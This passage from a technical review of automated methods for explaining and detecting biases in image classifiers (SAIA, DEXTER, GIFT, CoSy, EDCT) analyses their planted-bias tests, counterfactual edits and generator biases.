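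Many of the models with a demographic dependence follow a stereotype. One responds fully to an apron only if a woman wears it, and another to a tie only if a man does. An equal number reverse these pairings, to test whether the agent can find a dependence that stereotypes don't suggest.

### How well SAIA found the planted bias

The main measure, the *predictiveness score*, resembles the agent's own check. A program generates ten images that the classifier should score high according to the description, and ten that it should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of these 20 images that the classifier places on the predicted side of a threshold. A description unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would be right for about half of them.

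Li and colleagues plot these scores as curves. At both values of $\alpha$, the average rose steadily over the rounds and approached the score of the true description. SAIA finished ahead of three other methods:

- a description based only on the highest-scoring photographs, as in an earlier system called MILAN
- a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model
- the best of ten independent runs of that agent

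The last comparison is the most informative because it uses the run with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA still did better, so its advantage doesn't come just from more attempts.

SAIA's scores rose for gender, age, colour, state and setting. With the weaker dependence, they started lower and fluctuated in the early rounds, but rose about as much overall. They levelled off sooner with the stronger dependence.

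Some of this improvement is built into the procedure, since SAIA uses almost the same test to decide whether to continue. The test also relies on generated images, so a wrong description can do well. Suppose a vase detector depends on flowers, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and a detector score of 0.8 for every vase, and the agent wrongly concludes that it prefers vases on tables. In this invented example, the generator adds flowers to six of the ten vases on tables and to two of the ten elsewhere:

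| Pictures | With flowers | Average score | Correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vases on tables | 6 | 0.51 | 6 |
| Ten vases elsewhere | 2 | 0.22 | 8 |

The wrong description has a predictiveness score of 70%, and the gap between the averages might be enough to make the agent stop.

A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the descriptions themselves. GPT-4 compared SAIA's description and a competing method's with the true description, and chose the closer one. For the stronger dependence, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time against each competitor, where 50% would mean no preference. SAIA's lead was smaller for the weaker dependence.

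This is a modest advantage, though the forced choice may understate it. If the two descriptions were equally good for 80% of the models and SAIA's was better for the other 20%, the judge would choose SAIA's 60% of the time. The figure could also be 60% if both descriptions were usually wrong, because the judge has to choose one anyway.

### Unexpected and combined attributes

SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the reversed demographic pairings than for the stereotyped ones, although they improved from round to round. Li and colleagues think the gap is probably due to the language model's priors, which narrow the range of hypotheses it generates and bias it towards conclusions that fit those priors.

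The image generator may also contribute. Li and colleagues report that it almost always draws a man when the prompt is "a person wearing a tie". An agent that doesn't specify a woman would rarely see the pictures that reveal a bias toward women in ties. The predictiveness score also depends on generated pictures, so it could be lower for unusual pairings even when the description is right.

Some of the reversed pairings, such as women with laptops and men with books or umbrellas, are common. If the agent's expectations cause the gap, it might be wider for rare pairings.

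Li and colleagues also built ten models that each depend on two attributes. Five give a full score only when both attributes are present, for example when a bench is wooden and on a beach. The other five give a full score when at least one is present.

| Attributes needed | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
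| Either | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

For the bench detector that needs only one attribute, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". This is related to the true attribute, since park benches are often wooden, but it doesn't mention wood.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops looking once it has found one attribute, but this can't explain the three models for which it found neither. Another possible reason is that changing one attribute at a time can fail when either one is enough for a high score. If an editor turns a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one, the score stays high because of the beach. If it moves the wooden bench to a city, the score stays high because of the wood. Neither attribute appears to matter, and only removing both would reveal the dependence.

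### How far the composite models resemble learned bias

The composite models are an easier test than most trained classifiers would be. SigLIP needs a phrase to check for an attribute, so the composite models' biases are easy to name. A trained classifier may depend on a cue with no obvious name, such as the pale strip at the bottom of the wolf pictures. A pipeline could do well on all 130 models and still miss such a cue.

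The agent's instructions also contain useful hints. They list contextual, demographic, technical and spurious biases as possibilities, and their two sample answers are preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. The planted biases include white objects and beach settings. An agent without these hints might do worse, especially in the early rounds.

A composite model's bias is also unusually strong. Li and colleagues found that the models lost less than five percentage points of accuracy with a discount of up to $\alpha = 0.3$, but accuracy dropped sharply above 0.5 and eventually fell to between 5% and 25%. A classifier with a bias of 0.9 would fail so often that its developers would notice the problem without needing an explanation. The dangerous biases leave average accuracy nearly intact and correspond to values below 0.3, which the main tests did not cover.

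The right answer is also a little less exact than the formula suggests, because the model depends on whatever SigLIP identifies as a beach. If SigLIP misidentifies a desert as a beach, the model responds to deserts too, and a description that mentions only beaches is incomplete.

An explanation method can work better on constructed classifiers than on trained ones. DEPICT's importance scores, for example, matched the truth much better for scene classifiers built to rely on one object than for those with ordinary training. SAIA works differently and may not show the same drop in accuracy, but its results on composite models don't rule one out.

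### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two trained models to which nobody had deliberately added a bias. One was CLIP, where the score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". The other was YOLOv8, an object detector tested for use in self-driving cars. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

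They then selected real photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores. The table also includes an attribute that SAIA found for wine glasses.

| Model and concept | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
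| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference has the same direction in every row, so it is unlikely that all five findings come from the generator. But its size changes considerably, from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and from 0.03 to 0.15 for cyclists.

Real photographs also differ in more than one respect. People on crosswalks may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars than other pedestrians, and either would make them easier to detect. The photographs therefore confirm that YOLOv8 gives higher scores to pedestrians on crosswalks, but they don't show that the painted stripes are the reason. Editing the stripes out of the same photographs and running the detector again would test that.

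The behavior found in CLIP is harder to call a fault. A picture of a teacher differs little from a picture of any other adult except in its surroundings, so a classroom is reasonable evidence. Also, when CLIP is used as a classifier, it chooses the phrase with the highest score. A classroom might raise the scores for "teacher" and "student" equally, which would leave the choice between them unchanged.

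### DEXTER's reports on age classifiers

Carnemolla and colleagues introduced a bias through the training data. They trained two versions of a classifier that sorts faces from FairFace into ages 20 to 29 and 50 to 59. One version was trained on equal numbers of men and women in each age group. In the other version's training data, men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older one, which encouraged the classifier to treat male faces as young and female faces as old.

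DEXTER produced one report for each age group and each version of the classifier, using its usual procedure of captioning 50 accepted images. The table summarises the excerpts that Carnemolla and colleagues published.

| Training data | Age group | Verdict | Biases listed, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many men | 20–29 | May be biased | Skin tone; idealised facial features; more men |
| Too many women | 50–59 | Biased | Youthful appearance; lighter skin and more women; neutral or serious expressions |
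| Balanced | 20–29 | No significant bias | None |
| Balanced | 50–59 | Not inherently biased | Possibly neutral or serious expressions |

All four verdicts match the training data, and both reports on the skewed classifier give the right direction of gender bias. The same generator, captioner and language model produced the reports on the balanced classifier, so a constant bias in those tools towards men or women can't easily explain the difference. Chance is harder to rule out because there is only one report for each case. DEXTER searches for the words of a prompt, and if the search happened to settle on "man", the captions would mostly describe men.

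The planted bias is much less prominent in the reports than the verdicts suggest. For the younger group, gender is listed last, after skin tone and facial features, and is described as a "slight focus on the overrepresentation of male subjects". For the older group, gender and ethnicity are listed as one item. A developer who didn't know which bias was planted would have several possible biases to investigate and no reason to single out gender.

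The reports probably emphasize skin tone partly because the captioner's instructions ask for a person's ethnicity and age but do not mention gender. Captions written to these instructions will describe skin tone whether or not the classifier responds to it. The language model's report on the balanced classifier cites the variety of skin tones as evidence of fairness. The reports may be right that the skewed classifier also prefers some skin tones, but the captions alone can't establish this. Comparing acceptance rates for faces with different skin tones would be a more direct test.

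The report on the older group also includes a clue that the language model seems to have misread. It says that the images accepted as 50 to 59 years old show mostly youthful features, and suggests that the cause may be social standards that equate youth with attractiveness. A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned from its training data to associate women with the older group, and so might accept pictures of young women as 50 to 59. The youthful faces would then result from the planted bias, but the report lists them as a separate problem.

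Carnemolla and colleagues also compared the reports with reference reports, which they produced by applying the same captioning and writing steps to real training images. A text-similarity model gave these scores:

| Age group | Skewed data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 50–59 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The DEXTER paper takes these scores as evidence that the reports agree with what the training data would reveal, but it gives no baseline, such as the similarity between a report on the skewed classifier and the reference for the balanced one. All the reports discuss bias in an age classifier, follow the same instructions and come from the same language model, so even reports with opposite verdicts might be very similar. If mismatched pairs also scored about 0.90, the published scores would not be evidence that DEXTER had found the planted bias.

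Another weakness of the references is that they describe the training images, and the classifier may have used only some of the information in those images. Any tendency of the captioner or the language model would also affect both reports and make them more similar. Human and automated raters also gave the same reports high ratings, but they were told in advance which bias to look for.

The Waterbirds set of bird pictures links each class to a background. DEXTER's search alone recovered this planted association, with words such as "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds and "woods" for landbirds. This suggests that the age reports may become vague after the search, when DEXTER captions the pictures and writes a report from the captions.

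### GIFT on simple scenes

Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on classifiers trained to follow a known rule. GIFT derives rules from counterfactual images and checks them by editing images. They trained two kinds of network on each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object", using images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. GIFT received no information about what the classes meant.

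For each classifier, the language model proposed two to six rules, and GIFT ranked them by causal effect. Zablocki and colleagues counted a test as a success if the true rule ranked first, as it did for 11 of the 12 classifiers. The figures here come from the first version of the paper, published in November 2024, which they have since revised. The table gives the causal effect that GIFT measured for each true rule.

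| True rule | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | 62% | 63% |
| Purple object | 71% | 70% |
| Metal object | 24% | 37% |
| Rubber object | 30% | 31% |
| Red metal object | Not proposed | 71% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67% | 72% |

In the one failure, GIFT needed the extra step of combining "red object" (43%) and "metal object" (12%) to reach the true rule (62%).

These numbers also provide a rare check on the causal effect. If a classifier follows its rule perfectly and the editor makes every change correctly, each edit should flip the output, for an effect of 100%. The measured effects are far lower. "Metal object" scored 24% even though it was one classifier's entire rule, which is less than the 43% for "red object", which was only half of another classifier's rule.

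Mistakes by the classifiers, or by the model that checks whether a concept is present, may explain part of the shortfall. But the editor is a likely cause, particularly for materials. A scene may contain several metal objects, and the classifier's output changes only if the editor removes all of them. Causal effects are therefore more reliable for comparing candidate rules for one classifier than for comparing different classifiers, and even then only if the editor handles the candidates about equally well.

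CLEVR is a favourable setting for GIFT because its counterfactual generator and captioner were both trained on CLEVR images, and Zablocki and colleagues chose an editor adapted to them. GIFT's success also depended heavily on descriptions of the changes between images. When the captioner described each image separately instead of comparing the two, GIFT succeeded for only four of the 12 classifiers, all with rules about a purple object or a metal object. The language model then had to infer the changes from separate descriptions of two crowded scenes, and it evidently failed to do so for the other rules.

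### GIFT on driving scenes and faces

The driving test used a classifier that had learned a bias from false labels. OCTET, the paper that introduced GIFT's counterfactual generator for these scenes, had trained a network to decide whether a car can turn right. In the training data, every picture with a vehicle on the left was labelled "cannot turn right", whatever the rest of the road looked like.

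From the counterfactual images, GIFT's language model produced 13 possible reasons for "cannot turn right", including wet roads, pedestrians and red lights. Three passed the correlation filter and went on to the editing test:

| Concept | Correlation score | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

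The planted bias ranks second on the list, which would count as a failure by the standard that Zablocki and colleagues applied to CLEVR. They argue that traffic in the left lane should immediately stand out to an evaluator because it is not a good reason for being unable to turn right. That is true, but the evaluator needs knowledge of driving to recognise it, and the causal effect doesn't supply that knowledge.

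"Dense traffic" may rank higher because it includes the planted bias. An editor that fills a road with vehicles will usually put some of them in the left lane. Adding vehicles only to the other lanes would distinguish between the two explanations. Dense traffic in the middle lane had a correlation score of only 0.3%, which is already evidence for the left lane.

The counterfactual images and the descriptions of changes both helped GIFT find the bias. People and language models had earlier guessed at possible biases without such images, and none had suggested the left lane. In OCTET's user study, 35% of participants missed the bias even though they could inspect the counterfactual images. GIFT also missed it when the captioner described each image separately. The language model needed about 20 pairs of images for the driving scenes, but as few as three for CLEVR.

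For faces there was no planted bias, only a partial clue. The classifier separates "old" from "young" faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and glasses are correlated with the label "old" in its training data. Glasses had the largest causal effect of any single concept, 10.5%, so GIFT's result agrees with the clue. Combinations had larger effects:

| Concepts changed together | Causal effect |
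|---|---|
| Receding hairline and forehead wrinkles | 8.2% |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 24.1% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 24.6% |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and wrinkles around the eyes | 26.8% |

Both pairs that include glasses had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Forehead wrinkles alone had an effect of 8.5%, which adds up to only 19.0% with the effect of glasses. The effect of all three features together did not exceed their sum of 28.0%, and the pair without glasses had no larger effect than forehead wrinkles alone. The classifier may rely on glasses mainly when other signs of age are present, or the editor may make a face look older in general when it adds glasses and wrinkles together.

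Zablocki and colleagues take the small effects of single concepts as a sign that the classifier is fairly robust and doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. The CLEVR results make this doubtful, because a concept that completely determined the output there showed an effect of only 24%. The face test used different editors, so the CLEVR figures can't be applied to it directly, but failed edits could explain some of the small effects there too.

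## Tests that disturb or replace one component

A planted bias tests the whole pipeline, so a vague or wrong explanation doesn't show which component is at fault. To find out, researchers can change one component, keep the others fixed, and compare the results.

### Starting DEXTER from the wrong word

DEXTER's search keeps a provisional best word for each blank in its prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", would distort the result. They did this for all 30 ImageNet classes in their main comparison and generated 100 images from each final prompt. The mean activation score was 76.8%, compared with 75.4% for the usual start.

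The search evidently recovers from a bad start, but its usual start is no better, because the program picks the first word at random. In one usual run for "grocery store", the provisional word changed from "fan" to "coffin" and eventually to "supermarket". With a misleading start, it changed from "motel" to "wedding", "bakery" and then "supermarket". A related word is arguably a better start than an unrelated one, as "lion" would be compared with "coffin" in a search that should find a tiger.

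The misleading word may also have had little chance to worsen the results. In the published algorithm, the stored loss for each provisional word starts at infinity. BERT gets no reward for choosing the provisional word while that loss is infinite, and any word with a lower loss replaces it. So unless the researchers gave the misleading word a finite loss, the first word BERT tried would have replaced it.

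Similar scores don't guarantee similar explanations either. For "patio", the usual search ended at "patio", while the search with a misleading start ended at "residence". Carnemolla and colleagues cite these word sequences as evidence that the search reliably arrives at the most meaningful word. But someone who sees "residence", unlike someone who sees "patio", would probably conclude that the classifier relies on the building.

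The test was meant to show that DEXTER's results don't simply reflect the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't change either model. If Stable Diffusion adds snow to nearly every picture of a husky, it will do so whether the search starts from "lion" or "fan". A more direct test would be to give Stable Diffusion a new bias, by training it further on pictures with an umbrella beside every husky, and then check whether umbrellas appear in DEXTER's report on dog sleds.

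### Putting the report back into the prompt

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the features named in DEXTER's reports affect the classifier. They used GPT-4o mini to extract from each report up to five short phrases described as likely to trigger the classifier. They then added these phrases to the class name, as in "a picture of a snorkel mask with young individuals and sharks", and generated 100 images. They describe this as a test of each report's single most important cue, but many of the prompts contain several cues.

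Adding the phrases raised the mean activation score from 64.7% to 81.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 7.4 to 25.2 points. Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The seven unchanged classes had already scored 100% with the class name alone, so the phrases couldn't have helped. The phrases raised scores for 20 of the 21 classes that had started below 100%.

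| Class | Phrases from the report | Class name alone | With phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | Women wearing miniskirts | 19% | 100% |
| Hockey puck | Ice hockey gameplay; player confrontations | 0% | 79% |
| Snorkel | Young individuals; sharks | 41% | 94% |
| Space bar | Grid layouts; framed artworks; black-and-white imagery | 6% | 57% |
| Dark glasses | Facial hair; an older man | 8% | 20% |
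| Rifle | Individuals in dark clothing; jackets; sunglasses; aiming | 85% | 68% |

The other two decreases were small, five points for "bubble" and one for "tank". Carnemolla and colleagues call "rifle" the only clear failure and treat it as evidence of hallucination. With 100 images per prompt, the 17-point drop for "rifle" is nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the captions may have described the images correctly. "Sunglasses" is an ImageNet class too, so adding sunglasses could make the classifier choose that class instead of "rifle". The people in jackets may also have left less room in the picture for the rifle.

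A hallucinated cue could equally well raise the score. A language model that knew only the class name "hockey puck" would probably mention ice hockey, and those words would help the generator draw a puck even if no caption had mentioned them. To detect hallucinations, somebody would have to compare the report with the captions and the captions with the images.

The improvement is still evidence that the reports contain something useful. ChatGPT's descriptions of the same classes, which used no information from the classifier, had scored 59.9%, slightly less than the class names alone, so a language model's general knowledge doesn't automatically raise the score. The comparison isn't exact, because the descriptions had a different format. A closer control would use phrases in the same format from a language model that had seen only the class name.

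The score also applies to the whole prompt rather than to each phrase. For "space bar", a classifier that recognises keyboards might respond to any grid of rectangles. The phrase "grid layouts" could then account for the entire rise from 6% to 57%, and the framed artworks might contribute nothing. Testing each phrase separately would show which ones matter.

Stable Diffusion also generates the images for both the reports and this test. The report on dog sleds mentions specific dog breeds as well as snowy landscapes. If the generator adds snow to pictures of those breeds, the breeds will seem to matter in both the report and the test.

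Carnemolla and colleagues also generated three new sets of 100 images for each of eight classes. The standard deviation of the scores between sets was at most 2.5 points, so random variation in sampling images is a minor concern. However, a systematic bias in the generator would recur in all three sets.

The DEXTER paper concludes that its method "avoids propagating biases or hallucinations from intermediate models". The experiments support a narrower claim, that the search doesn't depend much on its first word and that phrases from the reports usually help Stable Diffusion produce images that the classifier accepts. None of these tests replaced Stable Diffusion, BERT or GPT-4o mini with another model.

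### CoSy and the choice of generator

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, examined the generator more closely. CoSy is the benchmark of generated images on which LINE's labels scored 0.95. If a unit's responses to $n$ photographs are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and its responses to $m$ images generated from a description are $b_1, \dots, b_m$, CoSy's two scores are

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

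where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of the responses to photographs. The AUC, which is the score given for LINE, is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more strongly (0.5 is chance level). The MAD, or mean activation difference, measures how far apart the averages are.

Kopf and colleagues compared two generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, on 50 ImageNet classes. They used CLIP to measure how closely the generated images resembled real photographs of the same class, with 1 as the maximum similarity. Stable Diffusion XL averaged 0.72 and Stable Cascade averaged 0.69 with the most detailed prompt, "realistic photo of a close up of" the object. Both averaged 0.64 with "a painting of". The prompt's wording therefore affected similarity more than the choice between these two generators did.

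The generators differed more in variety. The average similarity between generated images of the same class was 0.84 to 0.89 for Stable Diffusion XL, depending on the prompt, and 0.92 to 0.94 for Stable Cascade. Stable Cascade's images varied less, so a detail repeated across fifty of them, such as a wooden table under every coffee mug, could affect the score more.

These comparisons are between images, and even a small difference between images might change the scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by running LINE with different generators. Images from FLUX.1 activated 100 units in a scene classifier somewhat more strongly than images from Stable Diffusion XL, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each generator also had a recognisable style. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended towards realistic photographs, while FLUX.1 produced the most cinematic images. Style might matter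 for a unit that responds to dramatic lighting, even if it makes little difference on average.

Kopf and colleagues next tested whether networks respond differently to generated images and photographs. They chose 50 output classes in each of four ImageNet classifiers and compared 50 generated images per class with real ones. The median response was slightly higher for the generated images, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes. This is reassuring for common objects but less so for the cues that explanations are supposed to uncover, because the objects that classes name are easier to generate than a cue such as a pale strip at the bottom of the frame.

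They also checked whether CoSy can distinguish a correct description from a random one. For the output units, whose correct labels are known, the average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 with the true class name and 0.44 to 0.49 with a random class name. A random name is an easy mistake to detect, though. If a unit responds to snow and the generator adds snow to every image of a dog sled, "snow" and "dog sled" could both score close to 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues also point out that neither the AUC nor the MAD passes every check in a later set of checks designed for such measures.

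CoSy can also give a correct description a low score. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of units, scored average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, while a system that chooses from a long list of words scored 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that generators have trouble depicting such abstract concepts, which probably lowered MILAN's scores considerably.

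They respond that this difficulty also reflects the quality of the descriptions, since people should be able to understand an explanation. That is a fair point about a vague description such as "similar patterns", but anybody can understand "white areas". If a unit really does respond to white areas, the low score is due to the generator's limits. Descriptions also score worse for early layers of a network, where units tend to respond to simple features such as colours and textures. This may be because the descriptions are poor or because the generator cannot draw what they describe.

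### Replacing the editor and the language model

Editing real photographs can test a unit's description. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the object named in LINE's label for a unit and measured the unit's response again. When they removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding unit's response fell almost to zero. In other cases the edit failed to remove the object or left visible artefacts, and the researchers could not tell whether the label or the edit was at fault.

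Two studies from Mercedes-Benz researchers address this problem. The method, introduced by Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, is called EDCT. It tests vision-language models that answer questions about photographs, rather than image classifiers, but it combines a language model and an image editor in much the same way as GIFT:

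1. The target model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks a visual feature mentioned in the explanation and writes an editing instruction.
3. An editor changes that feature.
4. The target model answers the same question about the edited photograph and explains its new answer.
5. A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited photograph.

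The score is the share of edits for which both fit. In one example from *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), the target model based its answer on the strings of a racket. When the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the target model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

Both studies repeated the test with different tools but kept the same target model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One language model both chose the features and judged the results.

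| Year | Language model | Editor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | FLUX.1 Kontext Max | 0.674 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.657 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-235B | FLUX.1 Kontext Max | 0.555 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.584 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.61 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-235B | FLUX.2 Max | 0.60 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.53 |
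| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | FLUX.2 Max | 0.54 |

Changing the language model moved the score by 0.06 to 0.12, and changing the editor moved it by at most 0.03. Scores from different years aren't comparable, because the later study used different photographs and a different scoring rule. The later rule accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence still supports it, for example when a car without headlights is still recognisable as a car.

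The same language model chooses the features and judges the answers, so we can't tell why it matters so much. One model may choose features that are harder to edit, or it may judge the answers more strictly. Changing only the judge while keeping the edited photographs would separate these two effects. The scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.036 when Ding and colleagues repeated the 2026 test five times with the same tools. A difference of 0.01 between editors is well within that range, and even a difference of 0.08 between language models is not conclusive by itself. But the language model made more difference than the editor in every comparison in the table.

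In 2025, Ding and colleagues suggested that the choice of editor may matter little once editors are good enough. That may not apply to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two editors with similar average scores might also fail on different photographs. For pipelines like DEXTER, the results are a reason to repeat the captioning and report writing with another language model, which would not require a new search.

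### Checking that an edit stayed in its region

The 2025 study had no automatic check on the edits. If an editor returned a photograph unchanged, the target model could give a correct answer and still fail the test. Ding and colleagues added such a check in 2026. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and identifies the object to change.
2. Two vision models find and outline the object. They use the edited photograph if the instruction adds an object, and the original otherwise. The program enlarges the outline slightly to obtain a region $M$.
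3. The program aligns the two photographs and compares them pixel by pixel. It sets $\Delta(p) = 1$ if the colour or structure at pixel $p$ has changed noticeably, and $\Delta(p) = 0$ otherwise.
4. It calculates the share of changed pixels inside and outside the region:

$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M}\Delta(p), \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p \notin M}\Delta(p)$$

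Here $|M|$ and $|\overline{M}|$ are the numbers of pixels inside and outside the region. An edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. If it fails, the researchers run the editor once more, and about a fifth of the failed edits then pass. They leave the remaining failures out of the score.

The check rejects edits that do nothing or redraw the whole scene, but its limits are loose. For example, if a photograph has a million pixels and the region covers 100,000 of them, an edit can pass with just over 10,000 changed pixels inside the region and almost 270,000 outside it.

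Entangled edits can also pass. When an editor ages a face while adding glasses, the region covers only the glasses, so the new wrinkles count as changes outside it. But if the face fills a fifth of the photograph, the editor could change every pixel of the face and still stay below the 30% limit. Stricter limits would catch some of these edits but would also reject more good ones. They would not help when the unwanted change falls inside the region, for instance if the editor changes a car's shape as well as its colour when asked to change only the colour.

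To validate the check, Ding and colleagues asked two people to judge 128 edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 115 edits (90%) and with the other on 122 (95%), while the two people agreed with each other on 111. However, both people accepted most of the edits, at least 100 for one and 112 for the other, so a check that accepted everything would have agreed with them on at least 78% and 88% of the edits. The automatic check did better than that, but by less than its agreement rates alone would suggest.

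Leaving out failed edits avoids mistaking a concept that the editor can't draw for one that has no effect. Pipelines such as DiffEx or GIFT would benefit from this if they reported how many edits they had discarded for each concept. Otherwise readers couldn't distinguish a concept with a small effect from one for which only a few easy photographs remained. The check works best for objects with a clear outline. It works less well for replacing snow with grass, which changes most of a photograph, or for changing the lighting, which isn't confined to one region.

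Ding and colleagues interpret their tests more cautiously than Carnemolla and colleagues do. For Ding and colleagues, a failed test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but a passed test means only that the particular edits they tried revealed no inconsistency.

### Running a pipeline on a randomised classifier

An explanation should depend above all on the classifier it explains, so replacing the classifier may be the most revealing test. Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER on four ImageNet classifiers. It labeled the class "jeep" as biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in a version trained to resist small changes to the pixels. It labeled "lion" as unbiased in all four classifiers and "baseball player" as biased in all four.

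They suggest that the bias for baseball players comes from the training data that the classifiers share. But DEXTER also uses the same generator and language model for every classifier, and the language model is given the class name. It might therefore label almost any set of captions about baseball players as biased, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

A classifier with random weights would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers already use this control for heat maps, where it is called the *model parameter randomisation test*. They replace the learned weights with random numbers and compute the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the classifier learned. The tests of DEXTER, LINE, CoSy and EDCT described above used only trained networks.

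For DEXTER, the outcome would depend on which classes the random network predicts. Such a network often assigns nearly all images to a few classes. If it never predicts "dog sled", DEXTER will accept no images and should produce no report. If it predicts "dog sled" for every image, DEXTER will accept whatever the generator produces. Any claim in the report that the classifier relies on snow would then come from BERT, the generator or the language model, because the random network has learned nothing.

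The same sentence might still be true of the trained classifier, which may rely on snow. The control would show only that the report is weak evidence that it does. We also shouldn't expect an empty explanation for every part of a random network. Even random weights make some units respond more strongly to bright or colourful images, so a description such as "bright areas" could be correct for those units.

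A variant would test the language model alone. The researchers would keep the trained classifier but swap the class names in the instructions for the report, so that the captions for "dog sled" were labeled "golf ball". A report based on the captions would describe dogs and snow. If the report described small white balls instead, the language model must have relied on the name.

These controls would add little computing time. Running DEXTER's search on a random network for all 30 classes would take about five hours, and swapping the names requires no new search. The researchers would also need to run DEXTER more than once on the same trained classifier to learn how much its reports vary when every component stays the same.

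## What image generators and captioners get wrong

Running DEXTER on a random network could show that a claim about snow came from DEXTER's tools, but not what those tools tend to add or leave out. Researchers have measured these tendencies in image generators and vision-language models, usually to study social bias or how well a model follows its prompt. Their figures can replace some of the invented error rates in the earlier examples.

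### People in neutral prompts

A prompt such as "a photo of a scientist" leaves the person's gender to the generator. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al., 2023) tested Stable Diffusion and other generators on 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) examined whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, using an automatic program to classify the faces in 8,000 generated images of 20 occupations. Men made up 77.0% of the people from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women are 48% of American scientists but were at most 18% of the generated ones.

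Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels, smaller than the size SDXL was built for, so SDXL's figure may differ in normal use. Still, the skew is large, and it affects the pipelines because DiffEx and LINE use SDXL and DEXTER uses version 1.4, the immediate predecessor of 1.5. Captions of images from these generators could describe more men than women even if the classifier ignored gender.

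*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators with four phrases that mean nearly the same thing, using 400 images for each phrase from each generator. A program classified about 96% of the people from each generator as white. The table gives the share it classified as men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
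| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Suppose a classifier accepts every picture of a man and no picture of a woman. It would accept 99% of the pictures GPT Image 1.5 generates for "a human being" and 28% of those it generates for "someone". If a pipeline used one phrase in prompts with a suspected attribute and the other in prompts without it, it could report this difference as an effect of the attribute. SAIA is open to this error because a language model writes its test prompts freely. Using the same noun in both sets of prompts would prevent it.

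Asking the generator for a balanced group is less dependable. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five occupations with five generators, including FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3. Some generators produced more varied people, some overcorrected and produced people who were alike in a new way, and some barely changed their output.

### Properties that come along unasked

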